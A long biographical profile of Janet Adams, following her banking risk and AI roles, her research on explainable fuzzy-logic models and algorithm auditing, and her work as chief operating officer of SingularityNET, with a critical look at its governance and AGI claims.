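# Janet Adams: from bank risk and AI roles to chief operating officer of SingularityNET

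## Her banking career, from software testing to head of AI at TSB

Janet Adams is a technology executive based in the United Kingdom. She worked in banking technology, regulation and risk for more than two decades, and took a master's degree in artificial intelligence near the end of that time. In 2021 she joined SingularityNET as chief operating officer. SingularityNET, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel founded in 2017, runs a marketplace for AI services on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) and does research towards artificial general intelligence.

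In banking, conduct means how a bank treats its customers and behaves in markets, which regulators supervise separately from its financial soundness. Risk and controls work means identifying what could go wrong in a business and running checks meant to prevent or catch it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the breadth of human intelligence, able to handle unfamiliar kinds of task. Decentralised AI is AI that many independent parties, rather than one company, build, run and govern, often coordinating through a blockchain.

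Most of this account of Adams's banking career comes from Adams herself, through interviews and the short biographies that conference organisers print. These sources include fewer dates for her more senior jobs.

### From Imperial College to RBS

*Voice of Experience*, Anderson's profile of Adams for the careers site The Glass Hammer, gives the most detailed account of her early jobs. It was published in March 2012, when Adams worked at the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS). Adams had a master's degree in petroleum exploration and geosciences from Imperial College London, but most jobs in that field were on rigs or abroad, so she went into IT. She began as a self-employed software tester and then became a project manager. Anderson names no clients from this period, but other accounts name British Telecom and GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric. Financial firms needed a great deal of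 such work at the end of the 1990s, because banks had to prepare their systems for the euro and for the millennium bug, the risk that software storing years as two digits would misread the year 2000. Adams mentioned both to Anderson and said that during the 1990s she moved into large change management jobs, which involve planning and making changes to an organisation's systems and ways of working.

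Adams probably received her Imperial degree in 1985, though only Imperial's own records could confirm the year. Anderson gives 1985, while a 2025 profile gives 1995. The speaker directory Eventible lists an "MSc DIC" in petroleum geosciences (DIC stands for Diploma of Imperial College), which supports the subject and the college but has no year. Adams told Anderson that she entered the IT business of the 1980s because geoscience jobs were few, and that she reached the big change jobs in the 1990s, after working as a tester and a project manager. A 1995 degree would have come a decade after the career change that supposedly followed it. However, she also said the internet was emerging when she started, which fits the mid-1990s better, and either date could be a one-digit error.

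Adams came to RBS as a contractor in the mid-2000s to manage a project implementing changes from the International Accounting Standards Board, whose accounting rules companies in many countries follow. The timing is plausible, since listed companies in the European Union had to report under those rules from 2005. She liked the bank's culture and stayed. She next led a multi-million-pound programme to change the corporate bank's internet banking, then worked as a senior change manager and as a chief operating officer. In a large bank, a chief operating officer commonly runs the staff, budgets and projects behind one division, so this was a smaller job than being chief operating officer of a whole company.

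In mid-2011 she became head of strategic projects and change management for Group Regulatory Affairs. The British government had taken a majority stake in RBS during the 2008 financial crisis, and regulators around the world were now rewriting their rules. Adams had run change projects since the 1990s. Her task now was to work out with all of the bank's divisions and functions how to respond to the new requirements, and then to get the changes made.

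### Taktile and the Compass network

One of the achievements Adams was proudest of in 2012 was a management method she called Taktile. She devised it as head of delivery for the corporate bank, while running a programme to raise customer satisfaction among the bank's clients. The name combines the German word *Takt*, a musical beat, with "agile", a family of methods in which teams work through small trials and frequent releases. Her team had to deliver something every three days, to customers or to colleagues with a stake in the work, whereas agile software teams more often work in cycles of one to four weeks. With such short deadlines, a manager has to split large tasks into pieces that somebody can finish and show, and mistakes come to light within days. The method would be less suited to work that cannot be divided so finely, such as replacing a bank's central ledger.

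Adams told Anderson that performance improved dramatically and that satisfaction rates soared in nine months. This is her own account, and Anderson gives no scores or comparison with other teams. At that pace, the team would have made roughly sixty to ninety deliveries in nine months, depending on whether weekends count. The whole purpose of the programme was to please customers, so even a large rise in satisfaction might be due more to what the team delivered than to how often it delivered.

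Adams was also active in RBS's networks for women. The group-wide network, which RBS had run since 2007, had more than 5,400 members in 38 countries by the time of the profile. She helped to launch Compass, a separate network for women in the investment bank, and served as its deputy chair. By her count, Compass had over 1,000 members within a year. She said such networks mattered because women in finance lacked senior women to learn from, and she had found two mentors at RBS herself.

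### Conduct at HSBC

The dates of Adams's jobs are least certain for the seven years after Anderson's profile. At some point in that period she became global head of conduct at HSBC. She gave that title in an interview with Waters, *SingularityNET COO Champions Decentralization to ‘Win the Artificial General Intelligence Race’*, which appears to date from late 2025. She said there that she had spent half her banking career on large projects before moving into conduct and regulation. AIIA, a conference organiser, published a biography of her while she worked at TSB, a British retail bank, and listed HSBC among her previous employers. Together, the interview and biography place the HSBC post after RBS and before TSB, between spring 2012 and spring 2019, but neither gives a start or end year.

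There is also little record of what the job involved day to day. Adams told Waters that everything she learned in it was about serving customers and not taking advantage of them. HSBC's *Our conduct*, an undated policy statement, lists related outcomes by which the bank judges itself. Staff should understand what customers need and sell with customers' long-term interests in mind. Products should offer a fair exchange of value without undermining competition, and the bank should put its mistakes right. HSBC makes each business and central function responsible for conduct within its own activities, and each must be able to produce evidence of its approach. The policy does not describe Adams's post, but one can infer from it that a global head of conduct would mostly set the common standard and test whether the businesses meet it, since the businesses themselves design and sell the products.

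Her time at Barclays is even harder to date. AIIA lists the bank after HSBC and RBS and says only that her experience at the three covered commercial and investment banking. If the list is in reverse chronological order, she worked at Barclays during her contracting years, before RBS, but the order may be arbitrary.

The figure cited most often in descriptions of this period also comes from Adams, who told Waters that she had managed "$200M projects across seventy markets". She did not name the bank or make clear whether the amount was for each project or for several combined. The 2012 profile indicates a cost for only one programme, the internet banking work at RBS, which Adams described to Anderson as "multi-million pound". That description is compatible with her later figure but does not confirm it.

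### Two jobs at TSB

By May 2019 Adams was at TSB, and event organisers gave her three different titles within six weeks. On 16 May she was "Head of AI". For an event on 12 and 13 June, Informa Tech listed her as "Head of Strategic Projects and Performance, SME" (small and medium-sized enterprises). On 25 June she was "Head of Risk and Controls, Head of AI, SME Banking", according to Intelligent Automation Network's *Agenda Day 1*.

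Two sources resolve most of this conflict. The agenda of 25 June lists both jobs as one joint title, and AIIA's biography also says she held both at once in TSB Business Banking. "Head of AI" and "Head of Risk and Controls" were therefore two halves of one position, and organisers picked whichever half suited their audience. "Head of AI, TSB Bank" suggests responsibility for AI across the whole bank, but the fuller versions place her in the division that served smaller businesses. The Informa Tech title remains unexplained. It names the same division and resembles the title she had held at RBS, so it may be an earlier TSB job that the organiser had not updated, or a further duty alongside the other two.

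It is less common for one person to have worked in both AI and risk. A head of AI wants to put models into use, while a head of risk and controls has to consider what happens when they go wrong. Adams spoke about both at the conference on 16 May.

### NextGen Banking London, May 2019

The conference was NextGen Banking London, a one-day event on AI that the financial technology publisher Finextra held in the City of London. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, lists it for Thursday 16 May, and a notice in SQA's *The AI Revolution in Banking and Financial Services* confirms the month and year. More than 200 people attended.

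Adams gave the opening keynote and began with how machine learning works, according to Finextra's running record of the event, *NextGen Banking London 2019* (2019). A neural network turns its input into an answer using numerical weights. In training, a computer compares the network's answers with the right ones and adjusts the weights, hundreds or thousands of times. She contrasted this with older techniques such as fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. In her view, AI beat humans only once it reached neural networks, and nobody had yet found the limit of what deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, could learn. She also called AI "the new electricity", a phrase that the computer scientist Andrew Ng had already made popular. Finextra used it as the headline of its report on the day, *AI is the new electricity*.

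On the panel after Adams's keynote, Jonathan Orritt, a data scientist at Santander, responded that deep learning would solve only 5% of a bank's problem. Adams argued in the discussion that banks had to educate their staff and invest efficiently before AI would give them any advantage, and that people overestimate what a new technology will change in a year and underestimate what it will change in a decade. She also warned that AI could widen the gender pay gap, and wanted girls to have the education and opportunity to take jobs in data. In the same year, according to her biography for the New York conference Mondo.NYC, she founded an informal group of women executives to study the effect of AI on women's jobs.

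Adams estimated that 10% of an AI project is the AI, which she called "the easy bit". Another 40% is data, including where it comes from and how it is cleaned, and the remaining 50% is regulatory risk.

She did not say whether these numbers referred to time, money or difficulty. The shares do not strictly belong to one total, because regulatory risk is a danger to manage rather than a task like cleaning data. It was a rule of thumb from someone whose other job was risk and controls. But as a rough guide to where the effort goes, it fits what bankers and their suppliers described during the rest of the day.

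Suppose a bank wants a model to decide on loans to small businesses. Fitting the model is the 10%, because an engineer can apply well-known methods to the bank's records. Preparing those records is a larger job. Staff have to collect records of past loans from several systems, correct them, and check whether earlier refusals would train the model to repeat an old prejudice. Sometimes the cases that matter are also very rare. NatWest, which was part of RBS, processed 2.2 billion payments a year and found fewer than a few hundred frauds of the kind it was looking for, and the payments company Vocalink had to do a lot of fine-tuning to get rid of false alarms.

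Jason Maude of Starling Bank told the conference that applicants would not trust a refusal if the only reason given was that the computer had said so. Monica Monaco, founder of the consultancy TrustEU Affairs, said that the only legal framework so far was in data protection law, specifically Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which limits fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. For everything else, a bank had to work out how general rules applied to its model. Adams had linked the ethics of AI to what Finextra recorded as the "Principles of Business". These were very probably the Principles for Businesses of the Financial Conduct Authority, the British conduct regulator, one of which requires firms to treat customers fairly. Nick Fahy, chief executive of Cynergy Bank, added that regulators seldom order or forbid anything, but instead point out the business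 risks and slow a bank down until it fully understands them.

As Fahy describes it, much of the burden of regulation is delay. That may be one reason banks took AI projects from trial to pilot but never into real use, as Roshan Rohatgi of RBS complained on Adams's panel, though he blamed immature systems. If Adams's proportions are even roughly right, better algorithms alone do little for a bank, because halving the modelling work would save only 5% of the project. Making the model's decisions easier to explain and defend could save a good deal more. That was the subject of Adams's master's dissertation at the University of Essex and of later papers.

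Nearly six weeks later she took the same concern to another London event. Intelligent Automation Network scheduled a session called "Conduct Framework for AI in Financial Services" for 2.30 pm on 25 June, and listed her with Alessandro Longo, an AI engineer at TSB, and Peter Smith, a non-executive director at Seneca IM. They were to cover the difficulties of managing AI risk in a bank, which models are explainable and suitable for which uses, and how to create a framework that keeps the use of AI appropriate, with a live machine learning session as well. This applied the discipline she had practised at HSBC to the technology she was now responsible for at TSB. Her Mondo.NYC biography credits her with founding the industry's first conduct framework for AI. The June agenda shows that she was presenting on the subject by mid-2019, but not that her framework was the first, which would require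 a comparison with what other banks and regulators had at the time.

That session is also the last firmly dated record of her at TSB. She had come across Goertzel's work in 2018, during her Essex degree. According to Mondo.NYC, she joined SingularityNET in 2021, so she left the bank at some point in the roughly two years after the session.

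## Her research on AI that banks can explain and audit

Adams studied part-time for her master's degree in AI at the University of Essex, from 2017 to 2019 by her own account. An AIIA biography from her years at TSB supports the end date, describing the degree as recently completed. Her dissertation was about accountability (who answers for an AI system's decision) and explainability (how well people can understand why the system reached it). She assessed different algorithms for nine uses of AI in retail and wholesale banking.

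In July 2020 she presented the same subject to specialists in an eight-page paper for the IEEE International Conference on Fuzzy Systems, written with Hani Hagras, a professor of AI at Essex. *A Type-2 Fuzzy Logic Approach to Explainable AI for regulatory compliance* (Adams and Hagras, 2020) also covers nine banking uses, and its full title repeats the dissertation's three aims of regulatory compliance, fair customer outcomes and market stability. The paper is therefore very probably a condensed version of the dissertation.

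Adams and Hagras compared three kinds of model. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A neural network can pick up more complicated patterns, but people can't tell from its weights why it made a decision. Type-2 fuzzy logic makes decisions with rules written in words. They also proposed a framework for accountability and explainability, and scored the models against it.

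Politicians were pressing for this kind of work. In 2018 a House of Lords committee concluded that it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could generate a full explanation of its decisions. The committee said this might mean delaying the use of deep neural networks, so a bank that did not want to wait needed a method that people could understand.

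### How type-2 fuzzy logic works

Computers usually apply a label such as "low income" with a sharp threshold. If the line is at $100,000, someone who earns $99,999 has a low income and someone who earns $100,001 has a high one, although no sensible lender would treat the two differently. *Toward Human-Understandable, Explainable AI* (Hagras, 2018) used this example to introduce fuzzy logic, in which a label applies to a degree between 0 and 1. In type-1 fuzzy logic, the simplest version, an income of $150,000 might be "low" to a degree of 0.3 and "high" to a degree of 0.7. Those numbers can be read as meaning that three people in ten would call the income low and seven would call it high.

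Using a single number means assuming that everyone defines "low" in the same way, but experts at three different banks probably would not. A type-2 set covers all of their definitions and gives the degree as a range, so an income of $150,000 is "low" to a degree of 0.3 to 0.5. In Hagras's simplified picture, every expert agrees that an income under $80,000 is low, and none would call an income over $180,000 low. Between those points, the degree falls as income rises, and the range is wider where the experts disagree more.

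The model then combines these ranges with IF-THEN rules. Suppose a bank's model contains the rule "IF income is low AND balance is high THEN default", where balance is what a customer owes on a credit card. For one customer, "income is low" holds at 0.5 to 0.7 and "balance is high" holds at 0.6 to 0.9. Multiplying the lower ends (0.5 × 0.6) and the upper ends (0.7 × 0.9) shows that the rule fires at 0.30 to 0.63.

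This range measures how strongly the rule applies to the customer, not the probability that the customer will default. Another rule, about a long time at the same address, might fire at 0.20 to 0.40 in favour of repayment. If both rules have equal weight, the model could compare their midpoints, 0.465 for default and 0.30 for repayment, and would predict default. A loan officer could tell the customer what counted for and against them.

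With 20 inputs, three labels for each input and up to three conditions in a rule, there are 32,550 possible combinations of conditions, far too many for a person to review. Evolutionary search can choose among them. It starts with random selections of rules and scores each selection on how well it predicts. It then keeps the best selections, mixes them, makes small random changes and repeats the process many times. *Explainable artificial intelligence mechanism* (2025), a US patent filed in October 2019 for a closely related type-2 system, covers a method that prunes the list of candidate rules and then runs this kind of search on the rest.

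The search can also favour small sets of short rules. Hagras described earlier work, some of it his own, that kept each rule to between three and six conditions even when the system had thousands of inputs. With a small set, some customers will match no rule, so the system classifies them by their similarity to the rules it does have. This seems a weaker explanation, since the bank would be giving a customer a reason that did not quite apply.

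Adams and Hagras gave a rule from one of their trading models that applied in 315 of 1,001 instances. The count alone doesn't show how often the rule was right, but a risk manager could pull out those 315 instances to check. The manager could also ask whether the rule's conditions would still make sense in a falling market.

Banks can also keep an opaque model and explain its decisions afterwards. One popular technique, LIME, makes small changes to the inputs behind one decision, records how the model's outputs change, and fits a simple model to the results. Hagras objected that users cannot easily tell which other cases an explanation covers, so a bank might wrongly apply one customer's explanation to another. A later variant gives a single IF-THEN rule with sharp thresholds, whereas he argued that people weigh several points for and against.

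The 2025 patent also covers explaining an opaque model's decisions afterwards by training a type-2 fuzzy model to imitate it. The imitation's rules can be easy to read and still misdescribe the original model. Adams and Hagras instead tested fuzzy logic as an alternative to neural networks. If a bank uses the fuzzy model to make the decision, its rules produce the decision, so the bank doesn't need a second model to explain it.

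### How the models performed

Five of the nine uses were in trading, where the authors measured precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. The fuzzy models had the best precision on the full data sets, but neural networks did better on the test data.

The test results matter more than those for the whole data set, which includes the instances each model learned from. A high score on the whole set may partly come from fitting those instances too closely. Test data is held back from training, so it is much closer to what a bank faces when it trades on tomorrow's prices. On this evidence, a bank that cared only about precision should have chosen a neural network for the five trading uses. A bank would also want to know how many good trades each model missed, since a model can reach high precision by making very few predictions.

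The argument for fuzzy logic therefore depends on how much an explanation matters, which varies between uses. A person refused a loan has a strong claim to a reason, and in the United States the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give one. Trading usually involves no such person, and every lost point of precision may cost money, but others, such as the bank's risk managers and supervisors, still need to understand the model. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, warned in 2017 that wide use of models nobody could interpret or audit might add to risk across that system. Adams later argued at SingularityNET for neural-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

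The scores against the framework are weaker evidence than the precision figures, because Adams and Hagras wrote the criteria and also did the scoring, and a framework for explainability will tend to favour a method designed to be readable. A better test would be whether loan officers or customers could use the explanations to spot a bad decision. This would be the most direct test of Hagras's central claim that lay users could read fuzzy rules.

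The authors also used only public data, which makes their work easier for others to check but leaves out much of what makes AI difficult in a bank. Adams estimated in 2019 that the AI was the easy part of a project. The experiments mostly tested that part, and did not show whether the fuzzy models would work well on a bank's own records.

Adams and Hagras thanked the banking software company Temenos for access to its platform. Hagras very probably worked for Temenos at the time. In 2012 he had co-founded Logical Glue, a London firm that sold explainable AI based on fuzzy logic, and he was its chief science officer. Temenos (2019) announced on 17 July 2019, a year before the conference, that it had bought the firm for £12 million, and quoted Hagras as "delighted and excited to be joining the Temenos family". An undated author biography, The Next Web's *Hani Hagras*, lists him as chief science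 officer and head of the AI business unit at Temenos, alongside his Essex post. It mentions generative AI, so it was probably written some years after the paper and does not by itself show where he worked in 2020.

Temenos had a direct commercial interest in the method. In *Towards the widespread adoption of explainable AI in Banking*, the company used Hagras's example of the $150,000 income to promote type-2 fuzzy logic to banks, and named Logical Glue's patented systems. The paper is therefore best read as a study by people close to the product. To their credit, they reported the test results, which favoured a rival method.

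### The algorithm audit paper

Even a readable model can be unfair or insecure. Adams's other main publication deals with these wider risks. It surveys algorithm audits, which are formal checks, modelled on financial audits, that an algorithm is legal, ethical and safe. Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2021) posted it as a preprint with 20 authors. *Royal Society Open Science* published the peer-reviewed version, *Towards algorithm auditing*, on 15 May 2024, with 22 authors. Adams is eleventh on both lists.

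The authors divide the risks into four areas:

- **Privacy:** whether the system could leak personal or critical data.
- **Fairness:** whether it treats people or organisations unfairly.
- **Explainability:** whether users and developers can understand its decisions.
- **Robustness:** whether it is safe and hard to tamper with.

The team's overview for the OECD's AI website, also titled *Towards algorithm auditing*, has five areas because it separates performance from robustness. The areas affect one another. For example, making a model easier to explain may reduce its performance, a trade-off Adams and Hagras saw in their trading results.

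An auditor can examine these risks only as far as the algorithm's owner allows. Koshiyama and colleagues describe seven levels of access and give a typical application and suitable checks for each. The explainability checks are closest to Adams's earlier work.

| Level | What the auditor has | Check on explainability | Typical application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indirect view of the process | Checklist | Sales forecasting |
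| 2 | The model, to query | Which inputs matter most | Cyber security |
| 3 | Also the input data | A simpler model that imitates the original | Recruitment |
| 4 | Also the real outcomes | Accuracy of the explanations | Credit scoring |
| 5 | Also control of the model's parameters | Stability of the explanations | Facial recognition |
| 6 | Also the goal set for the model's training | Complexity of the model | Algorithmic trading |
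| 7 | Everything, including documents | Full documents and specific explanations | Self-driving vehicles |

The difference between levels 3 and 4 matters in lending. In another invented example, 80% of applicants in group A would repay a loan, compared with 60% in group B. In both groups, the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so it approves 76% of group A and 62% of group B. An auditor at level 3 can see only the gap of 14 percentage points, and may suspect discrimination. An auditor at level 4 can also see who repaid, and would find that the model makes each type of error at the same rate in both groups.

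Both auditors are right, because the first measured equality of outcome and the second measured equality of opportunity. Koshiyama and colleagues point out that no algorithm can meet every reasonable definition of fairness at once. Real lending is even harder to audit, because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so even an auditor with level 4 access would have to estimate this.

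An audit also covers only the standard that the auditor applies. New York City's Local Law 144, for instance, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but a tool could pass such an audit and still break privacy law. The authors expected algorithm auditing to grow exponentially over the following decade. Some of them had a stake in that forecast, since one listed affiliation is Holistic AI, which sells AI governance and auditing services.

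It is unclear what Adams contributed. Her experience in bank risk and her work on explainability would have been useful, but the paper had 22 authors from universities, companies and government, so her share could have been anything from a whole section to comments on a draft. The paper is good evidence that she took part in an early and serious attempt to define the field, but not that she led it.

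The affiliation "Ainstein AI, London" is almost certainly Adams's. The journal numbers affiliations in author order, and Ainstein AI comes between the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors and the Technical University of Munich, which match Andrew Knight and Christina Hitrova, the authors listed on either side of her. Her role at Ainstein AI and its dates are unknown. The affiliation may go back to the 2021 preprint, in which case she could have worked there between leaving TSB and joining SingularityNET. She had been at SingularityNET for about three years when the final version appeared.

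### The "first Conduct Framework for AI"

According to her Mondo.NYC biography, Adams founded the industry's first such framework, which is the largest claim made about her work in this field. Its stated purpose was to guide financial firms towards uses of AI that benefit customers and societies. The earliest known trace of it is her London session in June 2019.

No public copy of a document with that name is known, and no bank is known to have adopted it. The closest published work is probably the accountability and explainability framework in the 2020 paper. The two overlap, since her Intelligent Automation Network session and the paper both dealt with matching models to uses. But conduct is broader than explainability, because a bank could fully explain a model that leads it to sell people loans they do not need.

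At least one comparable framework is older. In November 2018, seven months before the London session, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published its FEAT principles (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency) for the use of AI and data analytics in finance. They cover much of what a conduct framework for AI would need. Adams may have begun her own work before then, as she had been studying at Essex since 2017, but there is no dated draft to show it.

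The claim could still be true in a narrower sense, because the FEAT principles came from a regulator and Adams may have been the first person in a bank to treat AI as a conduct issue, or the first to use the name. Nobody can check even this narrower claim without a text or a date. The biography's claim, as worded, is unproven and probably too strong. There is better support for saying that she was among the earlier people in British banking to argue in public that conduct standards should apply to AI.

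Britain has continued to rely mainly on its general financial rules. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a July 2026 review for the Financial Conduct Authority, Mills (2026) judged the existing framework sound and recommended adapting it as AI becomes more autonomous. The framework includes firms' duty to seek good outcomes for customers and the personal accountability of senior managers.

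## How she joined SingularityNET and what she does there

By 2021 Adams had left banking for SingularityNET, a technology project that faced far fewer outside checks than banks do. It launched in November 2017 and was based in Amsterdam when Silicon Luxembourg interviewed her at the TNW technology conference, probably in 2023. The project's founder, Ben Goertzel, had been trying to build AGI since 1998, when he worked on a system called Webmind. He wanted AGI to have no single owner, so SingularityNET combines his research with a blockchain business.

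### The marketplace, the token and the research

Developers use SingularityNET's marketplace to sell access to AI services. A developer might publish a program that translates speech and charge customers each time they use it. The customer can also be another AI program, such as one that summarises foreign news and buys translations. The marketplace was meant to let students and academics earn money from an invention without founding a company or selling it to a large one. An interviewer for The Cryptonomist remarked to Adams, apparently in 2023, that the marketplace did not seem very busy. A year later it was still in beta and lagged behind the market, according to *Decentralization Blueprint*, a long review of SingularityNET's management by its elected Supervisory Council (Rachmany, Ospina, Cusma and colleagues, 2024).

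Customers paid with a token called AGIX. Each token also gave its holder one vote, and the largest decisions needed a 65% majority. In April 2024 holders voted to merge AGIX into a joint token with two partner projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol. SingularityNET issued new tokens every month. Half went to the SingularityNET Foundation, which employs the core staff, and 30% to Deep Funding, a programme in which the community votes on grants for AI projects.

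The AGI research centres on a software framework called OpenCog Hyperon. It combines neural networks, logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, which all work on a shared knowledge graph that stores facts as links between things. The Cryptonomist attributed an answer describing this design to Adams, but the speaker claims to be an AI researcher working on Hyperon, so the words are almost certainly Goertzel's.

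Suppose a system of this kind monitors a bank's loans to small businesses. A neural network processes the news and adds to the graph that a borrower's largest customer has gone bankrupt. A logic engine combines that fact with a stored rule that firms often miss payments after losing their main source of income, and infers that the loan has become riskier. Evolutionary learning tests variants of the rule and keeps those that predict best, much like the search for rules in the fuzzy models Adams had studied. A loan officer could then read each step of the reasoning.

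This understandably appealed to Adams, whose dissertation was about explainability. However, the neural network at the start of the process remains opaque, and if it misreads the news, the logic engine will give a clear explanation for a wrong conclusion.

### How she got the job

Adams has said that she first came across Goertzel's work through podcasts while studying at Essex. She told Waters that this was in 2018 and that she admired his plan to put AI tools on a blockchain where they could interact. She bought SingularityNET's token, and the organisation later asked her to speak to it about AI in banking. They then lost touch. During the pandemic she wrote to Goertzel again with an idea for a festival of AI and West African music, and in 2021 she became chief operating officer.

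This account comes only from Adams, but it fits what else is known about her. By spring 2019 she was running AI for TSB's small business division, so she could speak about AI in banking from experience. Her Eventible biography also mentions her interest in African music. She says the festival, rather than her banking expertise, put her back in contact with Goertzel, although the expertise presumably helped her get the job.

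The month of her appointment is unknown, and no SingularityNET announcement of it is known. She held tokens, and so had a financial interest in the project, before she worked for it. She told Waters that she had always believed in Goertzel's vision but became convinced of it only in 2025.

### What she runs

Adams's Eventible biography, written in or after mid-2022, lists her responsibilities as technology, operations, marketing, investment, accounting and payments, partnerships, business development, decentralisation and Deep Funding grants. Future Blockchain Summit, a conference where she spoke, printed the same list. Mondo.NYC's version leaves out the financial duties and the grants.

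Goertzel did the research, and in late 2025 Adams told Waters that she was responsible for "everything outside AGI". This included teams in narrow AI (systems built for one kind of task), cloud computing, blockchain and engineering, as well as finance and marketing. She also helped to launch new companies.

Adams ran many teams but did not necessarily control the organisation's direction. In 2024 the Foundation's leadership set its strategy centrally, and Rachmany and colleagues wrote that the strategy mostly meant developing Goertzel's ideas about AGI and finding money and partners to support them.

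Other executives also took charge of areas she had overseen in 2025. In July the ASI Alliance (2025), which SingularityNET had formed with its partners, announced that David Taylor would be chief marketing officer of both organisations. In September SingularityNET appointed Joe Honan to lead Singularity Compute, its for-profit computing business (Harme, 2025, *Joe Honan appointed Chief Executive Officer of Singularity Compute*). Either man may have reported to Adams, but she probably did less of the day-to-day work there afterwards.

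Her own project at the time was ASI:Chain, a blockchain for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). IT Brief UK's *SingularityNET stories* reported its launch on 19 November 2025. Adams told Waters that most blockchains process messages in batches, whereas ASI:Chain used a language called Rholang to let computers on the network message each other directly. A second language, MeTTa, which SingularityNET had been developing for four years, would let smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) reason about a decision instead of following simple commands. A developer version was already running, and she expected the main network to open in the first half of 2026.

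She was especially excited about finance, where agents could carry out complex transactions by themselves and leave a record that nobody could alter. A bank's head of risk and controls would find this both attractive and worrying, because a permanent record helps an auditor find out what went wrong but also makes an agent's mistaken payment harder to reverse.

### The pod system

Adams told TechRound's *Founder of the Week*, probably in 2025, that she had come from a large, risk-averse bank with clear roles and strict compliance procedures. She said SingularityNET was flatter, and people gained influence through agility and collaboration more than through their title or years of service. She completed her change of mindset, "from governance to innovation", by inventing a decentralised management system based on "pods", she said. The system drew on structured methods she already knew, and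 four years later she described it as thriving.

No public description of the system is known. In software companies, a pod is usually a small team with all the skills it needs to deliver one product. If Adams used the word this way, her pods had something in common with Taktile, the method she devised at RBS, which also broke large programmes into pieces that a small group could finish.

The *Decentralization Blueprint* offers some indirect support. Each team in the Foundation set its own tasks and chose its own tools. The marketing team used the project management software ClickUp, while others worked in Google documents. Attempts to get everyone to use one tool started with enthusiasm and then faded. But the Blueprint also describes the Foundation as a hierarchical organisation that worked much like other centralised ones.

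Both descriptions can be true if the leadership chose the work and the pods decided how to do it. That would be a sensible way to run a technology company, though many conventional companies do the same. Adams credited the system with helping teams deliver "a lot of breakthrough technology", but gave no figures for comparison with the period before it.

### Conduct, votes and safeguards

Adams sees fairness as the link between her two careers. The main lesson of her conduct work at HSBC was that customers come first, and she applies it to AGI, which she believes should serve as many people as possible. She fears that a few big technology companies or governments will own AGI, and has also named armies as possible owners. She wants a large community to build and govern it in the open.

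The comparison with banking is imperfect because conduct rules work partly through an outside regulator that can punish a bank. In SingularityNET's model, the community has to do much of the regulator's job, so effective oversight depends heavily on how much power the community actually has.

She described several safeguards to Silicon Luxembourg. Community members would vote democratically. SingularityNET would design its algorithms for beneficial purposes, and its neural-symbolic systems would be explainable and able to check their answers against a model of the world. Millions of people would help train the AI through a blockchain, exposing it to many different ethical views. She later told Waters that there were ethics, checks and safeguards at every stage, from data governance to development.

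SingularityNET's own Supervisory Council gave a very different account in 2024. Rachmany and colleagues found no ethics or safety oversight of the Foundation's decisions on AGI development. Neither AI services on the marketplace nor projects that received grants had to satisfy an ethics committee or provide proof of safety. The Foundation had begun writing a risk management framework, but it had no practical influence. A global initiative to gather the public's views on AI ethics was underfunded and apparently had no power to bind anyone. The Foundation also did not have to undergo an outside audit, although Adams had co-written a survey of why algorithms need audits.

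Voting was also limited. Only the Foundation could start a vote, and it decided who was eligible and how the vote would work. It negotiated the 2024 token merger in private before asking holders to approve it, and planned to release the merged body's constitution only after the result. Adams hoped millions of people would shape AGI, but fewer than 100 had voted in the Supervisory Council election.

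The council had publicly opposed the Foundation in the merger vote, which may have made its members more critical. But one of the review's four main authors was a Foundation employee, and most of the findings concerned plain facts, such as whether an oversight body existed. SingularityNET also deserves some credit for having an elected body that could criticise it so openly. The review came out more than a year before the interview with Waters, so SingularityNET may have added safeguards by then. No known public document shows the checks "at every stage" that Adams described, and she was responsible for decentralisation, according to her own biographies.

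Andre Cronje, founder of the blockchain platform Fantom, argued that blockchain and AI did not improve each other and that companies combining them were mostly trying to push up the price of their tokens. BeInCrypto's *Blockchain Essential for Democratizing AI, Says SingularityNET COO* presented his view alongside that of Adams, who accepted that democratic AI was possible without a blockchain but said it would take a huge amount of extra engineering, time and expense.

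Her reply answers part of Cronje's objection. A blockchain can be useful for recording votes and payments even if it doesn't make an AI system more intelligent. But it cannot make those votes democratic. Suppose each token carries one vote, 10,000 people hold 1,000 tokens each, and one investor holds 6 million. The investor has 37.5% of the votes and can block any change that needs a 65% majority, even if everyone else wants it. SingularityNET's Ambassador Program, which rewards community members for promotion and other tasks, avoids this problem by giving each core contributor one vote. In 2024, however, those votes gave its members no rights within the Foundation.

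### Her forecasts and the AI of 2026

In October 2025 Adams said that AGI was one to three years away, or between October 2026 and October 2028. Goertzel had given Cointelegraph the same range at a conference in Toronto (*‘In ‘93, it became clear to me AI should be decentralized’*), and since she left AGI research to him, her forecast probably followed his. It was also consistent with SingularityNET's earlier estimate of three to seven years. That estimate is in a BeInCrypto article that appears to date from 2023, which would put AGI between 2026 and 2030.

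In September 2026, slightly ahead of her schedule, some people in the industry said that AGI had arrived. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither had specified a definition or a test. Goertzel also leads that society, according to TWIML's *Ben Goertzel*, so it was not a neutral judge of a rival's success.

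Adams also said in October 2025 that neural networks fell short at reasoning, a claim that has held up less well. The AGI Society cited GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI agent explores unfamiliar environments without written instructions. The agent must infer the goal, build a model of how each environment works and plan its actions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

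The adapter preserves a model's reasoning, which is different from adding a logic engine, though a supporter of Goertzel's approach could say it shows how much depends on what surrounds a neural network. By October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was describing AI that worked at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*).

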